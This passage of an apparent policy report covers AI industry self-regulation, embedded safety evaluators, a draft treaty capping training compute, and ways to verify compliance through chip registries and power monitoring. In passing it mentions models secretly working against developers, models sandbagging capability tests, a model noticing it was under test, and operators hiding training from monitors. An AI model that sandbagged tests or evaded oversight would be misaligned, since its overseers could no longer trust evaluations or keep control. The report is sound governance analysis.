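| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
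| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates let outsiders partly check whether the companies are keeping the pledge. The six companies are due to hire auditors by early January, and anyone will then be able to ask for the auditors' names. But the minimum standards take effect a month later, so the auditors may at first have no agreed standards to check against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single method of testing, and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

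The accord also gives auditors a narrow task. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they assess whether controls "are operating as intended", so a company whose controls were meant to do little could pass easily. Auditors do not have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable or whether the company should have trained the model.

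The accord has no penalties, sets no limit on the speed of development and does not require companies to publish the audits, which go to a committee of the company's own board. President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord says it may make sense to write the measures into law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that a new federal task force has 120 days from 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is due just after the accord's final deadline, so it could cover whether the companies met the accord's deadlines, though the task force isn't required to include this.

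### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with the kind of access that Amodei promised in September and that Altman also promised for OpenAI. They can follow a model through training and ask the people who built it what went wrong, while a conventional tester may see only a nearly finished product for a few days, as Apollo did with Astra.

The companies soon found that openness conflicted with protecting trade secrets. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, because they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators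 at work. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its discussions accurately, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic gave METR much of what it had promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

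Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of the August risk report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, such as information about compute. If developers ever pledged to limit their training compute or the share of compute they use for research, embedded evaluators could confirm the figure without publishing it. Monitoring the chips would provide a separate check.

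OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected their terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second study is not agreed |
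| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

These are serious investigations by capable groups, but the assessors do not get employee-like access. Mowshowitz objects that the projects are short, that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and that the company limits whom they may talk to. The most important omission for a review of pledges, which he also points out, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

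OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Employees may not talk freely. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed one researcher's account. All three later described the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance against the company, but readers can see the gap for themselves by comparing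 the promise with the published terms.

Payment raises further doubts about independence. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, a specialist AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. METR is in a better position because it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But this funding does not give METR a right of access to developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them.

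### Comparing developers

Inside access makes it harder to compare companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR covered several developers but chose not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety. It also called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. One reader commented that METR had acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently and that it had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships.

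Wang and colleagues, by contrast, needed nobody's permission, so they could rank all 16 companies by name, but they saw only what the companies had chosen to publish. The recent agreements do not resolve this. METR has broad access at Anthropic but a single training run to study at OpenAI, so even the same assessor will not produce comparable findings about the two. Asking every company the same questions and publishing every refusal to answer would allow some comparison without exposing trade secrets.

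### Thirty years of Responsible Care

The chemical industry has been reviewing its own promises for much longer. Its US trade association created the Responsible Care program in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, assess their own progress every year and send the results to the association. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the program set no levels for pollution, required no outside verification, and had never expelled a member for failing to meet its requirements.

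King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies using a federal inventory of toxic releases, weighted by each substance's toxicity. At the start, members polluted more than expected given the size of their plants and the products they made. From 1990 to 1996, members' performance relative to others in their sector improved more slowly than that of non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. They found no sign that membership had sped up improvement.

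Judging by King and Lenox's comparison of members with nonmembers, the program deserves little of the credit for the industry's drop in toxic emissions. Total emissions fell by nearly half over the period they studied, so an association that reported only its members' progress could have claimed a great success. King and Lenox do suggest that the program may have helped indirectly by focusing attention on companies outside it, whose improvement sped up after 1990.

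Later estimates differ on how badly members did. In an analysis of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, researchers tried to correct for the kinds of company that join and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Another study found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution intensity, but only under some statistical assumptions. A program can plausibly do harm if companies use membership to hide that they have relaxed their efforts, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers correct for who joined.

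The association made third-party certification mandatory from 2005, a rare test of adding independent assessment to an existing pledge. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

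One possible reason is that the program's codes covered practices and let each company set its own pollution targets. An auditor could then confirm that a company had the required procedures without learning whether it polluted less. The White House Accord has the same weakness, since its auditors will check whether controls work as each company intends.

Researchers could discover the program's failings because US law requires plants to report their toxic releases to a public inventory. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, warns that it does not independently verify the data its members report. Frontier AI has no comparable public inventory, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for longer.

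King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry, whose own inspection body twice gave the federal regulator its assessments of plants. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

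## How a binding limit on training compute would work

US law gave the nuclear regulator the power to close a plant, but no regulator can yet stop an AI training run merely because it is too large. Several groups have drafted rules that would allow this. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. It contains fifteen articles of a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

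### What the MIRI agreement would ban

The agreement would treat training runs differently according to their size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Other runs of more than 10²² FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Free |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, far below today's frontier. That is about a twentieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4, one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and a tenth of the European Union's threshold. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the compute used to train the strong open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and because they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved.

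By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the compute limit. Many of these have public weights, so governments could not stop people from using them. The lower limit on further training is meant to prevent anyone from upgrading them substantially.

Before a run in the monitored band, a developer would have to report its code, data and planned compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would be at the data center and would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical staff could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The staff could also exempt work they considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even from the 10²⁴ limit.

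An earlier treaty draft, written by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, was simpler. Its main provision was a global compute cap, and it left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Miotti also co-wrote a proposal for a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. MIRI's draft gives no laboratory that exclusive right at the outset. It also covers chips and research in much more detail, because a limit on FLOP alone would be hard to enforce and would weaken as algorithms improved.

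### Chips and research

Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the agreement would limit how fast anyone can compute without supervision. Within 120 days, governments would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could complete a training run of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

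Large data centers could stay where they are, and their owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models for customers. But the rule would reach well beyond frontier developers. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track the chips. The governments in charge could also limit annual production, so that no country stockpiled chips to race with after leaving the agreement.

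The most contentious articles restrict research. They would prohibit or supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay free. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for doing it here:

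- Algorithms improve steadily. They cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.
- Progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.
- A different approach to AI might need few specialized chips, or none.

In the United States, such a ban would raise the question of whether it violates the constitutional right to freedom of speech. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the case that might have settled it.

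### Who could change the limit

The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, and perhaps the only ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only those two countries paused, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Other countries would therefore have to join, and the main incentive is that only members could buy AI chips or own large clusters of them.

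A technical body would propose changes to the thresholds, and either council member could veto them. In an emergency, the body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Scher and colleagues expect that requiring consensus will protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But the same requirement would make the limits just as hard to tighten. Because a fixed number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year, either government could weaken the agreement by refusing to lower the limit. A treaty could avoid this by scheduling reductions in advance and requiring both governments to agree before skipping one.

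### How a fixed cap loosens

Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, which is slightly slower than the threefold annual improvement that MIRI cites. If h is the halving time in months, a fixed cap C allows effective compute of

C × 2^(t/h)

after t months. Two years contain three halvings of eight months, so a developer that obeys the cap can then train a model with eight times the effective compute. If the halving time is four months, there are six halvings and the factor is 64.

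| Effect on a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute allowed after one year | 2.8 times as much | 8 times as much |
| Effective compute allowed after two years | 8 times as much | 64 times as much |
| Cap needed after two years to stay equally strict | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Time until a legal run matches one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today | 6 years | 3 years |
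| Time 16 H100s would need, two years from now, to match a 10²⁴ run today | 3 months | 11 days |

The last row shows why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. Without restrictions on research, a cluster too small to require monitoring could soon do the equivalent of a banned training run in a reasonable time. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and eventually home computers.

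Even a cap that nobody updates would greatly slow the growth of effective compute. If training compute rises fivefold a year and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, effective compute grows 200-fold in two years. A cap that froze runs at their current size would reduce this to eightfold, provided that algorithms kept improving at the same rate and helped small runs as much as large ones. Neither condition is certain. If the cap applied only to the largest runs, developers could use the compute they saved for thousands of small experiments, which might speed up the search for better algorithms.

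Recent evidence suggests that eight months may be too slow. In November 2026, METR analyzed the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the usual relationship between compute and loss would suggest a slowdown. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute or better data, so this result does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster.

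WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI itself. If the whole increase came from a doubling in the pace of algorithmic progress, the four-month column would be the better guide. Neither estimate isolates the effect of algorithms, so a government would have to set its cap without knowing how fast algorithmic progress would loosen it.

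### Compute spent after pretraining

A cap that counted only pretraining would be easy to get around, because pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. MIRI's limits also cover later training, including reinforcement learning, but they apply to each run separately, so a working treaty would need a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Some improvements also take very little compute. At the top of the range Heim and Koessler cite, these improvements would let a model trained with the permitted 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the amount used for GPT-4.

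Developers can also use more compute when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together. A limit on training compute does not cover this use because it does not change the model. Scher and colleagues left most such use unrestricted because, as of August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to help develop superintelligence. METR's finding about Anthropic suggests that judgment is out of date. Scher and colleagues also warned that once models could do much of AI research, an agreement would have to control how people used them, which would require more invasive checks.

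Fithian and Holliday's ten-year pause, proposed in October 2026, would instead rely on chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new frontier ones. This is plausible because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does. According to MIRI, low-bandwidth connections between chips would effectively restrict them to running models, at least with 2025 algorithms.

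Chips built only to run models would preserve much of AI's commercial value without requiring inspectors to judge every computation. But developers could still use them for part of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task before the developer updates it. The new chips could generate the attempts, and a smaller number of older chips could do the updating. Chips already in data centers would keep their full abilities, but they typically last only a few years, so the proposal would do little at first and much more by the end of a ten-year pause.

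### Limits that one country could impose

AI Futures Project has proposed rules that the United States could adopt without waiting for China. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. They could still prepare for the end of the pause, for example by generating training data.

In Gan's model, how much a developer learns about safety during a pause depends heavily on how it uses the freed compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that a developer learns about safety at half its usual speed if all its compute goes to customers, because it still learns from the models they use. If the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research instead, the developer learns at 2.16 times its usual speed, so a month's pause yields more than four times as much safety knowledge. These figures are assumptions,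 but they show why a law that only stopped capability research would waste part of the delay.

The rule requiring 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research would allow some development to continue. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then also help its rivals. The safety share could start at 5 percent and rise if the research proved productive. Companies would also have to stop training on customer data and buying AI-generated data, because otherwise a friendly customer could do part of their development for them.

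A third rule would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, such as nine months from the end of its training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a shorter delay. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using a new frontier model to train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

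How much a company loses by waiting to use a new model for research depends on how much the model would speed that research up. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, a company that waits 90 days does work it could have done in 75, so it loses 15 days. If the model would double the speed of research, the company loses 45 days. The rule therefore slows companies little while AI contributes little to research, and more if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Skeptics of rapid self-improvement should expect little delay from accepting the rule.

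Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait. By the same arithmetic, this delays each model by two to seven days. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. At fivefold annual growth, training compute rises by about 20 percent in six weeks. Both steps are small compared with the law Amodei wants, but the six-week delay is three times as long as OpenAI's training pause in the summer, and Anthropic says no incident prompted it.

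According to WPXI, Amodei also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds, unless safety and security have improved to match. This could stop development altogether if safety research stalled. The rule's strictness would depend on where lawmakers set the thresholds and who decided whether a company had met the conditions.

### Can a law promise both low risk and a short delay?

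AI Futures Project considers a legal limit on risk the best option if governments can carry it out well. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a given period, and a weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a threshold such as 1 percent a month. A company could comply by slowing down, monitoring its models more closely, or choosing a safer design that cost more to run.

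A ceiling of a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per month is much looser than US aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. If three companies each operated at the ceiling, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40 percent after 17 months and 60 percent after 30. A monthly ceiling therefore needs either an end date or a level that falls over time.

Governments would also want to limit the delay, so that a foreign rival did not overtake their companies. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a law can guarantee both. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes, as in the racing model, that a year of ordinary safety research removes nearly two-thirds of later danger, a guess derived from AI Futures Project's judgments.

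The example covers the same 18 months of development as before, with a ceiling of 4.9 percent a month for three companies together and a maximum delay of 12 months. Gan's calculation has three steps:

- Without safety research, the danger from running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to cut it in half nearly six times.
- If all compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months. Meeting the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.
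- The deadline allows 30 months in total. The law can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as the guess.

If productivity is below 57 percent of the guess, no rule can keep both promises. That figure is a minimum, because it leaves no compute for developing the model. Gan describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the guess. Companies put all their compute into safety research for the first year, then develop their models on the original timetable, starting a year late. Their compute has quadrupled by then, so they can match the original pace with an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety research.

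At 69 percent productivity, this policy lowers the probability of catastrophe to 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed baseline. But customers get no service for two and a half years and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The model also assumes that companies keep doubling their compute every six months, and it is hard to see how they could do so without revenue. If safety research is as productive as guessed, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of preparation, and they lose 4.1 percent of the value.

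A government therefore has to choose whether to risk breaking its promise about the length of the delay or its promise about the level of danger. Fixed compute shares make the delay predictable but leave the danger uncertain. A risk ceiling does the reverse, so the delay could become much longer than a rival would allow if safety research turns out to be unproductive.

### Measuring compute or measuring capability

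The proposals limit different things, and those that are easiest to measure tend to be furthest from the danger.

| What the law limits | What inspectors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | Number of operations | The same compute buys more capability each year |
| Research share | What each company's chips are doing | Total compute keeps growing |
| Age of models used for research | Which model the researchers use | Little effect unless new models speed up research |
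| Capability | Test results | A dangerous model may exist before anyone tests it |
| Estimated risk | Assessors' judgments | Nobody can verify the estimates |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. A compute limit can stop a training run before it starts, whereas a capability limit usually applies once the model exists, when it could already be stolen or cause harm inside the company.

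A company might also train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger a limit. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often catch this, for example by giving the model extra training on the relevant tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. Astra was often aware that it was being tested, which suggests that models themselves may make test results harder to interpret.

A ban defined only by capability would face these problems in full. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. To apply such a law in time, an official would have to decide that an unfinished model was going to exceed human abilities. MIRI's draft avoids this with a legal presumption that any unauthorized run above the compute limits is an attempt to build superintelligence,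 whatever the developer intended.

Compute rules are also harder for a government to abuse because the same FLOP limit applies to every company. Under rules based on subjective risk estimates, officials could use an estimate to punish a company they disliked.

The two kinds of limit work best together, with compute determining what is legal at any given time and capability tests determining when the rule has to change. Under MIRI's agreement, the technical body could test models trained in the monitored band, measure how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute, and propose a lower cap. AI Futures Project would similarly use capability scores to adjust companies' compute shares. This would correct for the way a fixed cap weakens over time, provided that the people with authority to lower it were willing to do so.

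### What a limit would cost

The most obvious drawback is that people would get some benefits later or not at all. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures and abundant robotic labor. They argue that the United States should prepare the means to slow AI research now, starting with steps that do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities, cost investors money and give up the US lead. They reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialized ones, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the loss. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a short delay would remove most of it, has much less reason to accept a halt lasting decades.

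Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that this objection seems to concern a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. The objection applies to a limit set only in US law, but much less to MIRI's design, which depends on China taking part and gives it equal power.

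Critics could also object that tracking chips and researchers would give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk but consider the alternative worse, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey its owners, and MIRI's researchers themselves doubt that it would obey.

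### Stockpiled compute and the end of a limit

A limit on training does not stop companies from buying chips. If compute keeps doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, companies would have four times as much after a one-year halt and 64 times as much after three years. Because research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, a company that went back to its old research share would then do research two or eight times as fast as it would have without the halt. This faster research would use up some of the time the halt gained, at the stage when models are most dangerous.

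Gan's two-stage policy implies limiting the share of compute that companies can use for research when development resumes. After a one-year pause, an eighth of a company's compute would be enough to match the original pace, and after three years less than 1 percent would. A compute cap would need a similar provision. If governments lifted a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP all at once, developers could train models hundreds of times larger without having studied any of the sizes in between. Governments could instead raise the cap in steps and test the models at each step.

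MIRI's agreement deals with the stockpile of chips through its power to limit chip production. Its researchers also considered destroying existing chips, so that a country that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would also lose the use of today's AI. Their compromise leaves existing chips in place, so a country that left could start racing much sooner.

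Scher and colleagues would make it difficult to leave the agreement. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over. A government determined to race for more advanced AI might refuse, and Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

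MIRI proposes that the planned end of the limit depend on conditions instead of a date. Governments might require a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success, broad agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored development project. None of these conditions has a numerical test. Changes need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the limit in place after the other was satisfied that the conditions had been met.

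An end date would prevent an indefinite halt, but it could arrive before anyone knew how to proceed safely. Whether to set one depends largely on how productive safety research is. Gan guesses that less than a year of concentrated work would be enough to keep danger under the ceiling, while Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough. A government unsure who was right could set a date for review, publish in advance what evidence would justify raising the cap, and raise it only as far as that evidence supported.

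## How compliance can be checked

A limit that governments adjust as evidence comes in works only if they can tell whether developers are obeying it. The information inspectors need depends on what developers have promised.

A safety pledge concerns conduct inside a company, such as which tests it ran on a model and what managers did about the results. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) notes that companies hold much of the best information about how far they have automated their research, and that the law requires them to disclose very little of it. It recommends that Congress require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents involving models they use only internally. Evaluators embedded in a company can see more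 than such reports would contain, but they still have to judge whether a test was thorough or a safeguard adequate.

Checking a compute cap requires evidence about where chips are and what they compute. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that declared training runs happened as declared, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data center. Under a safety rule, but not a cap, they also have to test whether the model has the required properties, which is the hardest task to define.

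No government has yet set up such checks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had all relied on developers to report their own compute figures.

### Which methods are ready

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart made similar estimates for a wider set of methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The table draws on both, and on Baker and colleagues.

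| Method | What it detects | Readiness in 2025–2026 | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and counts | Chips missing from declared sites | Less than a year to set up | How many chips a country has, and where |
| Data-center inspections and cameras | Chips that someone has added, moved or rewired | Usable now | Layout and equipment of the site |
| Power sensors | Work that does not match the declaration | Laboratory tests and simulations | When the chips are busy, but not the code |
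| Network taps | Undeclared traffic between chips | Designs only | Possibly data and parts of the model |
| Re-running declared training | False accounts of a training run | Needs research | Code, data and model, unless a trusted computer protects them |
| Hardware guarantees | Total compute used, or banned work | Two years or more | Little if secure, a great deal if someone has planted a back door |
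| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Usable now | Whatever staff disclose |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | In use, with unknown success | Nothing that the other side chooses to share |

The methods that governments could use immediately require physical access or people willing to talk. Methods that would confirm compliance while protecting secrets mostly do not exist yet. Ansari calls this a mismatch, because rivals who distrust each other most need the methods that are least mature. A national regulator has an easier job. It could start with cloud companies' billing records, which already show how many chips each customer used and for how long.

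### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for data centers. Only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centers hold AI chips, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Advanced chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories. Each country would declare its data centers and register the chips in them. Inspectors would count the chips, check the identities of a random sample, and install cameras to show whether anyone removed any chips.

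Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its first run on more than 100,000 chips, so a million could support a serious secret program, although many are probably older and scattered among small owners.

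Satellites can help find large sites. In the one public analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The next table compares what is visible from above with how quickly a site could exceed two of the proposed caps. The times assume chips run at full rated speed, so real runs would take perhaps three times as long.

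| H100 chips at the site | Power | Visibility from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually distinctive | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Resembles ordinary commercial buildings | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive features | 4 months | 320 years |

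Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. A single site able to exceed that cap within about a year would be large enough to see. MIRI's cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site too small for satellites to identify could exceed within weeks. Better algorithms will push governments toward lower caps over time, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden capacity the weakest point in enforcement. They also think a state might succeed in hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may be better at detecting such sites than the public analysis suggests.

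If registries recorded every new chip, inspectors would need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. That search would matter less as the old chips wore out.

Chips could also help verify their location. A chip would answer coded messages from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay would show the greatest distance the chip could be from each server. Ansari considers a software version feasible soon and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart expect a version that could withstand a hostile government to take at least two years, because a state with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and use it to fake the chip's location.

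### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to verify how the chips were used. The operator logs every job, and the inspectors verify enough of the log to show that the remaining chip-hours could not contain a banned run. The lower the cap, the more of the site's capacity they have to account for. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use less than 4 percent of that, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the site's capacity to rule one out, whereas a run of 10²⁷ FLOP could not be completed there in a month.

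Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model during training and record the data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors would choose some of these intervals at random, redo the calculations on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. The computer could be set up to reveal only whether the results matched. But it would need the developer's code and model, which Scher and Thiergart say a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Two rivals would therefore first have to build a computer that both were sure would not leak this information.

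Power sensors reveal much less because they sit outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 drew during permitted work, then looked for deviations. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, even when the operator had tried to disguise it. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too few to estimate a rate reliably. But if every chip produced false alarms at that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have over 1,000 an hour, so inspectors would have to look for many chips changing their behavior together.

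Kimpson's method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running work they know is training and seeing whether the monitor reacts. The test of the method used one chip and a small model, so it provides little evidence of how the method would work in a full data center.

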